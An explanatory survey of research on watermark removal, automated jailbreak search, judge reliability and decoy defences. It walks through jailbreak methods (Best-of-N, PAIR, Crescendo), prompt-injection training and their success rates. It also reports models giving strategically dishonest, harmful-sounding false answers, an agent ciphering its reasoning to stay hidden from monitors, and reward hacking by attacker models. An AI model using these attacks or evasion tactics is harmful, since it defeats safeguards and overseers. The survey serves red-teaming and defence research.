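Attackers can remove code watermarks even without a good judge. Programmers already have tools that rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, and if every edit is safe, the attacker doesn't need to check any of them. This is the special case of the original theorem in which c equals 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied such tools to code with three watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID. They measured detection by the probability that the detector gives a watermarked program a higher score than an unwatermarked one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Before the attack, this probability was above 0.9 for some settings of each watermark. Afterwards, all but 9 of 1,280 measurements fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

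These rewrites can reach only programs equivalent to the original, so they can never mix across all good programs. To prove that they still remove the watermark, the researchers had to assume that the detector's scores within each family of equivalent programs resemble its scores for code in general. They sampled 30 programs from each of 1,620 families and found no significant departure from this assumption in 96% of the families. Samples that small could miss modest differences, but the collapse in detection also supports the assumption.

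The researchers counted a program as good if it passed its tests, so their quality measure missed that the rewritten code is often very hard to read. That matters little to someone who only wants to run the program, but a teacher marking a programming assignment would probably notice. The researchers also sketch a watermark that might survive the attack by hiding the signal in the program's choice of library functions instead of its wording.

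### How a judge's errors add up

No tool guarantees that an edit to prose is harmless, so the attacker depends on the judge at every step. If each edit the judge accepts is harmless with probability r, independently of the others, then the probability that all n accepted edits are harmless is r^n.

| Accepted edits that are really harmless | All harmless after 10 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
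|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 3% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Harel-Canada and colleagues make this calculation for one of their judges. They use a figure of 70.9% and find a probability of 1 − 0.709^10, or about 97%, that the judge accepts at least one damaging edit within ten steps. The 70.9% appears to be the judge's F1 score. Their table gives the judge's precision as 71.7%, which would make the probability 96%. Some of the 2023 attacks ran for up to 200 steps. For a 90% chance that 200 accepted edits were all harmless, no more than about 1 in 1,900 accepted edits could be damaging.

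The formula exaggerates the harm to the final text. In one trial, people rated 48% of the texts from 150-step walks at least as good as the originals, while the formula would predict practically none. A later edit can replace a damaged sentence, and the judge can detect damage it missed earlier each time it compares a new version with the original. The 71% is also not really a rate per edit, because the researchers measured it on texts that had already been through 1, 10 or 20 steps.

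Errors that the judge makes consistently are more serious. If it never detects contradictions, it will accept every edit that introduces one, and repeating the comparison with the original won't help. The volunteers noted factual errors and continuity problems in the edited texts, which a judge that responds mainly to fluency could easily miss. The attacker can catch many of these by reading the final text once and discarding it if it is bad, but this won't show whether the watermark is gone.

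## Automated jailbreak search with a judge in the loop

An attacker searching for a jailbreak has to send every candidate prompt to the target model, and each reply gives some idea of how the search is going. Watermark removal, by contrast, uses the strong model only once, to write the original text.

Researchers usually automate this search with three components. An attacker model writes a message meant to obtain forbidden help. The target replies. A judge, typically another language model, reads the request and the reply and scores how fully the reply complies. The attacker model then receives the reply and the score and writes a new message. Researchers can use the scores to steer the search and to select the most promising result at the end.

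### Random changes and 10,000 tries

The search can work without an attacker model. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests to the target up to 10,000 times, with different random typographical changes each time, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available, gave harmful help for 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations. It gave harmful help at least once for 41% of the requests within 100 altered tries each, and for 78% within 10,000. A run of 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

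Newer models have long since replaced these targets, but the way success grew with the number of tries, N, is still of interest. It roughly followed a power law,

−ln(attack success rate) = aN^(−b),

where a reflects how hard the target is to break and b how quickly extra tries help. The two figures for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries nearly halves the left-hand side. On that trend, 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88% of requests. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

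The success rate grew much more slowly than it would if every request had the same chance of success on each try. In that case, 41% after 100 tries would mean over 99% after 1,000. Against Claude, 22% of requests had still failed after 10,000 tries because some requests are far harder than others, and averaging over easy and hard requests produces a curve that looks like a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the curve doesn't follow a power law exactly. Other researchers had reported that the success rate rises faster after a very large number of tries. The paper attributes this to the limited size of the test sets, because once only a few hard requests remain, the curve depends on those few. The trend is therefore a poor basis for Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that the method may eventually succeed on any request.

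The tries also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over N tries means little if the target keeps giving the same answer, and recommends counting how many of the N replies are distinct. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, trying 500 altered versions of each request succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as repeating each request unaltered 500 times.

When Hughes and colleagues resent a text message that had succeeded, it produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. An attacker using this method gets at most one useful reply and no reliable way to get more, so recognising that reply is essential. The GPT-4o judge sometimes accepted a failed attempt as a success, and because the search stopped at the first accepted reply, such an error could end the search for that request without a useful reply. The researchers read every accepted reply and removed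 the false positives. This made the success rate appear to level off for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, although an attacker who noticed the error would have continued searching.

### The capability gap

Random typographical changes require no skill, but they may require thousands of tries. An attacker limited to a few dozen tries needs better candidates. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker model's ability matters in that case. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The study covers over 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets.

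The researchers used two existing attack methods. In PAIR, the attacker model repeatedly rewrites a single message, and in Crescendo it works towards the request over a conversation. They removed the attacker models' safeguards, because refusals would have hidden how well these models could attack, and they instructed every target to behave safely. The attacker model also served as the judge during the search. Afterwards, a neutral judge from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, scored the replies. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful for a given request if any of up to 25 tries worked.

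More capable attackers broke more requests, and more capable targets resisted better. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues compare the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They first convert each score x, a number between 0 and 1, into a logit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

This is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near the top, where a few extra points represent a large improvement. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of mistakes and raises the logit by 0.75, while going from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it by only 0.20. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the fitted curve is

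attack success rate = sigmoid(1.73 × gap − 0.79),

where sigmoid(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)) turns log-odds back into a proportion.

An attacker that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.49, and a target that scores 0.85 has a logit of 1.73, so the gap is −1.25. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.94, and the sigmoid of −2.94 is 0.05. The curve predicts that this attacker will break about 5% of requests within 25 tries. The next table repeats the calculation for other attackers against the same target.

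| Attacker's score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −2.14 | 1% |
| 0.62 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.75 | −0.64 | 13% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 50% |

An attacker has to be somewhat more capable than its target to succeed on half the requests. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in the social sciences than with scores in science and mathematics, which would make sense if these attacks work mostly by persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues didn't see strong attackers disguise chemistry requests in technical jargon, though they had thought this might happen.

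Four early models from Meta's Llama family don't fit the curve. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Safety training may also explain part of the curve itself, because newer models tend to be more capable than older ones and to have had more of it. A developer who makes a model more capable without making it safer therefore can't count on attacks succeeding less often.

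The predictions also depend on the attack method. PAIR did better than Crescendo, and a stronger method would raise the whole curve. At the low end of the curve, the neutral judge's errors also matter. If the judge wrongly accepted 0.2% of failed replies, independently of one another, 25 tries would produce at least one false success for about 5% of requests, the same success rate the curve predicts for the attacker in the worked example. The judge's errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower that percentage, but a measured success rate of a few percent is still weak evidence that a weak attacker succeeded at all.

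*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine widely used targets. The attackers received instructions once, then planned and carried out whole conversations unaided. The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests, which seems to contradict the curve. On the curve, a pair would need a capability gap of about 2.5 to reach that rate, for example an attacker scoring 0.92 against a target scoring 0.50. But 97.14% is 68 out of 70, so the figure probably counts every request that at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs broke. If so, it shows how little a model's safeguards protect against a harmful request when an attacker can choose among many models, and it is consistent with a much lower average success rate per pair.

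### Swapping the judge

Each attacker model in this study scored its own attempts, so the capable attackers might have succeeded partly because they were also better judges. To test this, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same but replaced the judge inside the loop with other models. They then used the neutral judge to measure success in two ways. The first was whether the message that the inner judge rated highest had worked. The second was whether any of the 25 tries had worked.

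A better inner judge improved the choice of a single best message but hardly changed success over all 25 tries, so the judge was useful for selection but added little as a guide. One likely reason is that the attacker model already receives the target's replies, and a flat refusal or a half-answer indicates how close the attempt came. A search of 25 tries also leaves little room for the benefits of good guidance to build up.

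The researchers conclude that attackers gain little from costly judges. Panfilov (2025), in *Red-Teaming Scaling Laws & ASIDE*, a set of slides for a talk at Google, gave the finding the heading "Inner Judge does not matter (?)". The doubt is justified, because success over all 25 tries measures what the attacker model produced and assumes that someone later checks every reply to find the one that worked. The neutral judge did this in the experiment, but a real attacker would have to supply their own.

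How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone with a single request, who would know a good answer on sight, can read 25 replies in a few minutes and doesn't need a judge. Someone with 100 requests has 2,500 replies to read. If 5% of the requests succeed within 25 tries, and each of those yields one successful reply, about five of the replies are real successes. A judge that caught 90% of these and wrongly accepted 1% of failures would leave about 30 replies to read, of which four or five would be real successes. A judge that wrongly accepted 5% of failures would leave about 130. A better judge therefore saves this attacker a lot of reading without changing the success rate over 25 tries.

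An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one is worse off, because reading all 25 replies won't show which, if any, is right. For that attacker, the single-choice measure is more realistic, and it improved with a better judge. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw: an expensive judge inside the loop does little to help a short search produce a success, but the attacker still needs an accurate judge somewhere to make use of that success.

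Judging errors do more damage when the scores also train the attacker model. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a system that uses the judge's score as the reward. Faulty scores can lead to reward hacking, and the attacker model may learn to answer every request with the same error the judge accepted before. Where the target's task permits, the system can replace the language model judge with fixed rules or small classifiers, which reduces the risk if the rule is exact.

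### Whether compute favours attack or defence

Attackers with more computing power can make more attempts, but defenders can use computing power too, mainly for adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, add the successful attacks to its training examples with the right answers, and repeat. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured which side gains more from extra computing power. The team includes Tseng and Gleave, who also worked on the Go attacks.

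Most of their targets were classifiers, such as a model that decides whether an email is spam. This gave them an exact judge. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's label from correct to wrong, and the researchers made sure the true label stayed the same. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, adds a short string of tokens to the text and improves the string step by step. To do this, it uses the model's gradients, which show how each change would affect the answer, so it assumes much more access than a jailbreaker usually has to a commercial model.

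Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, one model was more vulnerable than another less than a fiftieth of its size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computing power an attacker needs, likewise finds that any benefit from size depends on the attack. Using more computing power for the attack steadily raised its success rate against models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

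To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues held the attack success rate at 2% and asked how much more the attacker had to spend as the defender trained for longer. For a given model, the relationship was roughly

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s,

with s less than 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled spending would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. When both sides double their compute, then, the attack succeeds more often.

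The comparison is about rates of growth and doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, which protects it against everyone, whereas the attacker in this study has to use more compute for each text. Even if the defender falls further behind with every doubling, most attacks could still take too much compute to be worthwhile. The result also holds model size fixed. When the same compute went into adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but the researchers extrapolated this and did not observe it.

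*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers defenders some further encouragement. It uses data from Howe and colleagues to measure how much adversarial training it takes to bring the GCG attack's success rate down to 10% and keep it there. Larger models needed less defence compute as a share of their original training compute. They still needed more in absolute terms, as Howe and colleagues had found, because each training step takes more compute for a larger model. The share is probably the more useful figure for a developer who has already paid for the original training.

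Both studies also show that the defender needs a good attacker to train against. In the newer one, no model of any size reached the 10% target after training on a weaker attack that added random tokens. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of a text and then tested them with strings at the beginning, and the protection did not carry over reliably at any size. KataGo's protection against the ring attack also did not carry over reliably to new versions of it.

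None of this accounts for a defender who also filters the output. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) observes that a jailbreak judge needs only the request and the reply, and that the target's operator has both. If a judge is good enough to show an attacker which replies are harmful, the operator can run the same judge and block them. A judge that the defender can copy therefore doesn't help the attacker get past such a filter. The attacker's one remaining advantage is time to judge, since a filter must judge every user's conversation at a price the operator will accept.

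### Buying tries instead of skill

With 10,000 tries, random changes to prompts jailbroke a leading model on 78% of requests, whereas the fitted curve gives a fairly capable attacker model only a 5% success rate against a stronger target with 25 tries. Much of the gap comes from the number of tries, but the targets and methods also differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

As a rough estimate, increasing the tries from 25 to 2,500 would raise the weaker attacker's success rate from 5% to a little over 40%, if its success grew with the number of tries at the rate Hughes and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has shown that the trend carries over to this kind of attack, and a commercial operator might well close the account first. Making 2,500 tries at each of 100 requests would also produce 250,000 replies, too many for an attacker to read. The cheap judge that seemed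 unnecessary at 25 tries would become indispensable, and the amount of reading left would depend on how many false positives it produced.

Attackers need fewer tries when their candidate prompts are better. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with an existing jailbreak technique and kept the same judge, the number of tries needed to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 74% of requests fell from about 6,000 to 274.

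Attackers also do better when they can learn from earlier attempts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared two ways of using the same number of queries. An attacker model made either separate attempts or successive ones informed by the target's earlier replies and the judges' feedback. The successive attempts succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of queries. This seems to conflict with the judge-swapping result, but both results would make sense if the attacker learns mostly from the target's replies. The experiment did not test this, because the attacker received the full replies and the judges' verdicts together.

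OpenAI trained the model GPT-Red to attack AI systems, mainly through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Success is easier to judge here than in most jailbreaks, because a program can often check whether the agent deleted a folder or sent out a password. GPT-Red could still cheat by changing things that no real intruder could reach, so OpenAI added automatic checks and gave invalid attacks no reward. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than human red-teamers did. It also beat GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, when both made the same number of queries. It reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and the company used it to harden GPT-5.6.

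With the number of queries held equal, GPT-Red's advantage had to come from skill at attacking, and training that skill took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. A weak attacker lacks that skill and has to rely on making many attempts. A cheap judge makes this practical by picking out the rare successes, which was often enough against the models of 2024. But the judge does little to make any one attempt more likely to succeed, so an attacker that is far weaker than the target and limited to a few dozen attempts will usually fail at all of them.

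## Whether answers that pass the attacker's judge are any use

Jailbreak studies usually count an attack as successful when a judge decides that the target did what the prompt asked. This measures whether the model complied, but an answer is useful only if it is also correct and the attacker can act on it. A chatbot that complies with a request for help opening a lock might still describe the wrong kind of lock, or give correct instructions that the attacker can't carry out.

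Most automated judges check only whether the model complied. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring rubric, gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. But a wrong answer can also be specific and convincing, and recognising the error takes expertise that a cheap judge and a weak attacker usually lack.

### How often judges agree with people

The HarmBench judge, which supplied the neutral scores in the capability-gap study, is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to decide whether an answer carries out a described harmful behaviour. Published measurements of its reliability seem to contradict each other. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and found that only 53% of the answers the HarmBench judge accepted were real successes. Luo and Han (2026),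 in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, labelled 500 answers themselves and found that the same judge's verdicts matched their labels 82% of the time when the target had no added defences and 90% when it had some.

The 53% is the judge's precision, while the 82% and 90% are its accuracy. Its accuracy on Huang and colleagues' answers was 80%, so the studies nearly agree. Precision was much lower than accuracy because most of the answers were failures. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports that only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes. The published rates imply that the judge accepted 62 of those 73 and 54 of the 257 failures (21%), so almost half of the answers it accepted were failures.

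Luo and Han instead sampled equal numbers of answers that automated judges had labelled as jailbroken and not jailbroken. If the judge made errors at the same rates as on Huang and colleagues' answers, it would have 82% accuracy and 80% precision on a sample split evenly between real successes and failures. The exact match with Luo and Han's 82% is partly luck, because they balanced their sample using automated labels rather than human ones.

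A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of failures in the test set. Huang and colleagues left out answers containing stock refusal phrases, which almost any judge gets right. Defended models probably refuse more often, which may explain why the judge did better on them. Mu found the judge 88% accurate on another set of 400 answers that included refusals.

An attacker's search is likely to produce a much smaller share of real successes than any of these datasets contains. The table shows how the judge would perform on other mixes of successes and failures if its error rates stayed the same as on Huang and colleagues' answers. It does the same for JADES, the best judge in Mu's comparison. JADES splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failures in that dataset.

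| Share of non-refusals that are real successes | Precision of the HarmBench judge | Precision of JADES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 96% |
| 22% (Huang and colleagues' dataset) | 53% | 87% |
| 1% | 4% | 19% |

At 1%, an attacker using the HarmBench judge would have to read about 25 accepted answers to find one real success, compared with about five using JADES.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the model that applies its instructions. When Huang and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT rubric on GPT-4o mini, it caught only 26% of the real successes and had an F1 score of 37.5%. Mu ran it on the same answers with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and got an F1 score of 85.0%. The Qwen model was newer and had been modified so that it would not refuse to read harmful text. Either difference could explain the improvement, and an attacker could make the same switch.

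All these figures measure agreement on whether an answer complied with the request. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the model understood the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. Their criterion did not require checking whether the answer was true.

### Asking a second judge

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of answers, where it tends to agree closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) argues that this agreement disappears on the answers that attacks produce. Its dataset has human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models, some given in response to plain requests and others to jailbreaks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges, including HarmBench's, matched the human labels only slightly better than guessing on average. Changing the score at which a judge calls an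 answer harmful would not have fixed this. On answers from one target, the probability that the judge JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and guessing would give 0.5.

The paper attributes the failure to three differences between the validation sets and real attacks: attacks distort the wording of answers, each target has its own style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. How the researchers chose the answers probably matters at least as much. To save labelling effort, they showed people only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the easy refusals but kept the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had misclassified, which other judges are likely to misclassify too. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests were one of the hardest sets to judge, even though no jailbreak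 had distorted them, and the HarmBench judge was right on them as little as 45% of the time.

The study is therefore weak evidence about how judges perform on everything an attack produces, but much better evidence about what happens when an attacker filters answers with one cheap judge and then checks the rest with another. The second check adds little, because the judges share many of their mistakes. For some requests, almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

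By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers (22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The 22% overstates how many answers would have helped an attacker, because the labellers counted partial compliance with disclaimers as harmful and were told to ignore whether code would run or instructions would work.

Errors of this size can change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted answers for each request. If each had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, five would give a 71% chance of at least one. The extra answers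 would not help if the judge made the same mistake on all five.

The study also found that answers from late in an attack's search were no more harmful than those from early on. The search may still have achieved something, because people saw only flagged answers. If it produced more and more of them, all equally harmful, this comparison would not show the increase.

### Answers that only sound harmful

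Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors or is harmless in practice for some other reason. The models did this even when they had other options, such as refusing. The researchers call this strategic dishonesty and suggest that it is a way out of a conflict in training. Training rewards models for being helpful, honest and harmless, but a model can't be both fully helpful and harmless when a request is harmful.

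These false answers fooled every output-based judge the researchers tested. The judges may have been responding to tone and form, which these answers share with real help. A judge would need to know the subject well enough to find the error. More capable models wrote more convincing false answers, so the problem is worst when a weak attacker has a strong target, because the attacker's judge probably knows less than the target.

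Panfilov and colleagues could detect the false answers reliably from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Fitting the weights requires examples of both kinds of answer. A probe can easily latch onto something irrelevant that differs between the examples, such as topic or length. The researchers therefore tested their probes on tasks where they could verify the outcome. They also used the probes as steering vectors, which means adding the direction given by the weights to the model's activations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A change suggests that the direction plays some part in producing the false answers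 and doesn't merely accompany them.

A developer can run such a probe, but an attacker who uses the model through a chat window can't, because they have no access to its activations. This gives the defender an advantage in evaluating answers. The advantage disappears when the weights are public, although an attacker with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

Safety testers who rely on an output judge will also count false answers as successful jailbreaks and conclude that the model is more dangerous than it is. They may also rank models wrongly, since the tendency to give false answers varied unpredictably even within a single model family, and the researchers found no apparent cause. Developers therefore can't assume that false answers will protect a model, though they could try to train models to give decoy answers.

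### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may do worse even when it is not writing false answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss and introduced a way to measure it. Forbidden instructions are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's own safeguards. They used versions about unicorns as the baseline, to check that the strange wording wasn't what made the problems harder.

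They define the tax as

jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse and A₁ is its accuracy when jailbroken, counting only questions that it answered. This is a relative loss. The absolute loss is A₀ − A₁, in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. When jailbroken with the rewriting attack PAIR, it lost about 91% of that accuracy. That left it solving between 8% and 9%, an absolute loss of about 85 points.

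The tax varied greatly among the eight jailbreaks. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little, as did retraining the model to answer. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related method got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time, while the largest loss of accuracy was 26%. A jailbreak's success rate gave little indication of its tax. The tax was not consistently lower for larger Llama models or higher for harder mathematics.

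In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that the tax falls steeply as models become more capable. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, from five benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The accuracies below are averages over the five benchmarks.

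| Model | Accuracy without jailbreak | Accuracy when jailbroken | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The relative losses are averages of the relative losses on each benchmark, so they differ slightly from what you would calculate from the other columns. For Opus 4.6, most of the loss came from a single benchmark about planning DNA cloning, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, the relative loss averaged 3.5%. Relative and absolute losses need to be kept separate because they can move in opposite directions. On the cloning benchmark, the relative loss fell from 31% for Haiku 4.5 to 25% for Opus 4.6, while the absolute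 loss rose from 18 points to 24.

An attacker probably cares less about either loss than about how good the jailbroken answers are. On every benchmark, jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore still get better answers from a strong model that needs jailbreaking than from a weaker one that answers freely.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies probably disagree about capable models because they used different kinds of jailbreak. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study, 19 hid the question in a cipher, such as one that replaces letters with emoji or chess moves. A model has to decode the question before it can answer, and stronger models are better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from one benchmark and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers, and that Opus 4.5 could read several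 ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

PAIR causes a different problem, because a rewritten request may no longer ask the original question. Nikolić and colleagues told the attacker model not to change the question itself, but rewriting the context can still change what the question seems to ask. Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 jailbreaks and found that methods that restate or repeatedly optimise a request often changed what it asked, so the target complied with something else. A more capable target has no obvious advantage here, since it may give a better answer to the wrong question. The Anthropic study used only fixed templates, ciphers and ready-made strings of text, so it did not test this kind of jailbreak.

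The jailbreaks that reduce a model's accuracy least don't change the question. Boundary Point Jailbreaking puts a string of text in front of the question to mislead the classifier that guards the model, and the model can ignore the string and answer as usual. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under this attack. This result matters more than the average across all 28 jailbreaks, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not assume that jailbreaks will make it much less capable.

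That advice is sound, but the 7.7% may understate the loss on real harmful requests. The benchmark questions were harmless, and the models would have answered them without a jailbreak. The experiment therefore measured how much the disguise degraded the answers, and could not have detected strategic dishonesty, which appears only when a model recognises a request as harmful. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the right answer was always among the options, whereas a model asked for a plan has no options to choose from.

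### Longer tasks

Errors add up over a long task, much as a judge's errors do over many edits to a watermarked text. If a task needs ten correct answers in a row and errors are independent, a model with 83.6% accuracy completes it 17% of the time, and one with 76.5% accuracy completes it 7% of the time. Losing 7 points of accuracy on each answer would therefore more than halve the success rate. This is a rough estimate, because a real agent can notice and correct some of its mistakes.

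Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test with an agent that had to complete open-ended biology tasks by searching the web and delegating work to other agents. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse, and tried nine jailbreaks on 30 tasks each. With the jailbreaks, the average score fell from 58.6% to about 35%, a relative loss of 40%. On the single questions, the same model's relative loss was between 8% and 15%.

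Much of this extra loss seems to come from staying hidden. When the researchers gave the agent an encoded task, it decoded the instructions once and then worked in plain English, which any monitor could read. They therefore told the agent to keep its reasoning and messages to other agents in cipher. The loss depended heavily on the jailbreak. A cipher that shifts each letter 13 places lowered the score by 1.7%, Morse code lowered it by 61%, and a jailbreak that hides the request in a long series of harmless examples lowered it by 76%.

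The agent wrote only 28% to 77% of its turns in code, depending on the cipher, so a monitor would probably have caught many of these attempts. Forcing the agent to use the cipher throughout might make it even less capable. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and one designed for agents might weaken it less.

### When the final judge is an experiment

The final test of a laboratory protocol is whether it works in an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not significant.

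So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit even from the models of mid-2025, and today's models are much more capable. It shows that a model's high score on written biology questions is poor evidence that a novice using it can do the work.

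Lack of skill also makes the experiment a worse judge. Suppose a novice has instructions that are equally likely to be right or wrong. Wrong instructions never work, and right ones work 20% of the time in the novice's hands. The other 80% of the time, the experiment gives a false negative by rejecting instructions that are right. After one failure, the probability that the instructions are right is

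(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

After one failure, the probability that the instructions are good is still close to 50%. If each attempt is independent, it takes ten failures to bring that probability below 10%. At two weeks per attempt, the novice would need about five months to reject one set of bad instructions. A skilled worker who can make good instructions work 90% of the time would get below 10% after a single failure.

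## Decoy answers that mislead the attacker's judge

When a model gives a false answer to a harmful request without being instructed to, it wastes the attacker's effort. Several research teams have proposed making systems do this deliberately. When the defender's judge detects an attack, instead of refusing, the system returns a decoy answer that looks like real help but contains none. If the attacker's judge accepts the decoy, the search may stop too early or continue in a useless direction.

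### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Refusals are easy to recognise because models word them in similar ways. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) lists 208 stock phrases, such as "I cannot complete that request", which a simple program could search for. An attacker who can discard refusals reliably has few replies left to examine. Each refusal is also a clear sign that the attacker model should try something else.

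In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded against a filter that refused malicious prompts. PAIR's success rate was 12% at the first step, 36% by the third and 100% by the fifth. The researchers conclude that the refusals guided the attacker. But they describe the sample as successful attacks, which suggests that they left out attacks that never succeeded. In that case, the rate was bound to reach 100%. They also didn't compare PAIR with an attacker that received no feedback, so the result doesn't show how much the refusals helped.

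Some judges mistake refusals for successful jailbreaks. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern-matching judges catch about 90% of real successes but also accept about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of replies were real successes, only about 3% of those accepted would be real even without decoys, so decoys matter more against attackers with better judges.

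### Why blocking fails in the end

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, compare blocking with decoys in a simple probability model. The authors work at Keysight, a technology company. Their model uses four quantities:

- d is the defender's miss rate, the share of harmful replies that the defender's judge lets through.
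- a is the miss rate of the attacker's judge, the share of harmful replies that it wrongly rejects.
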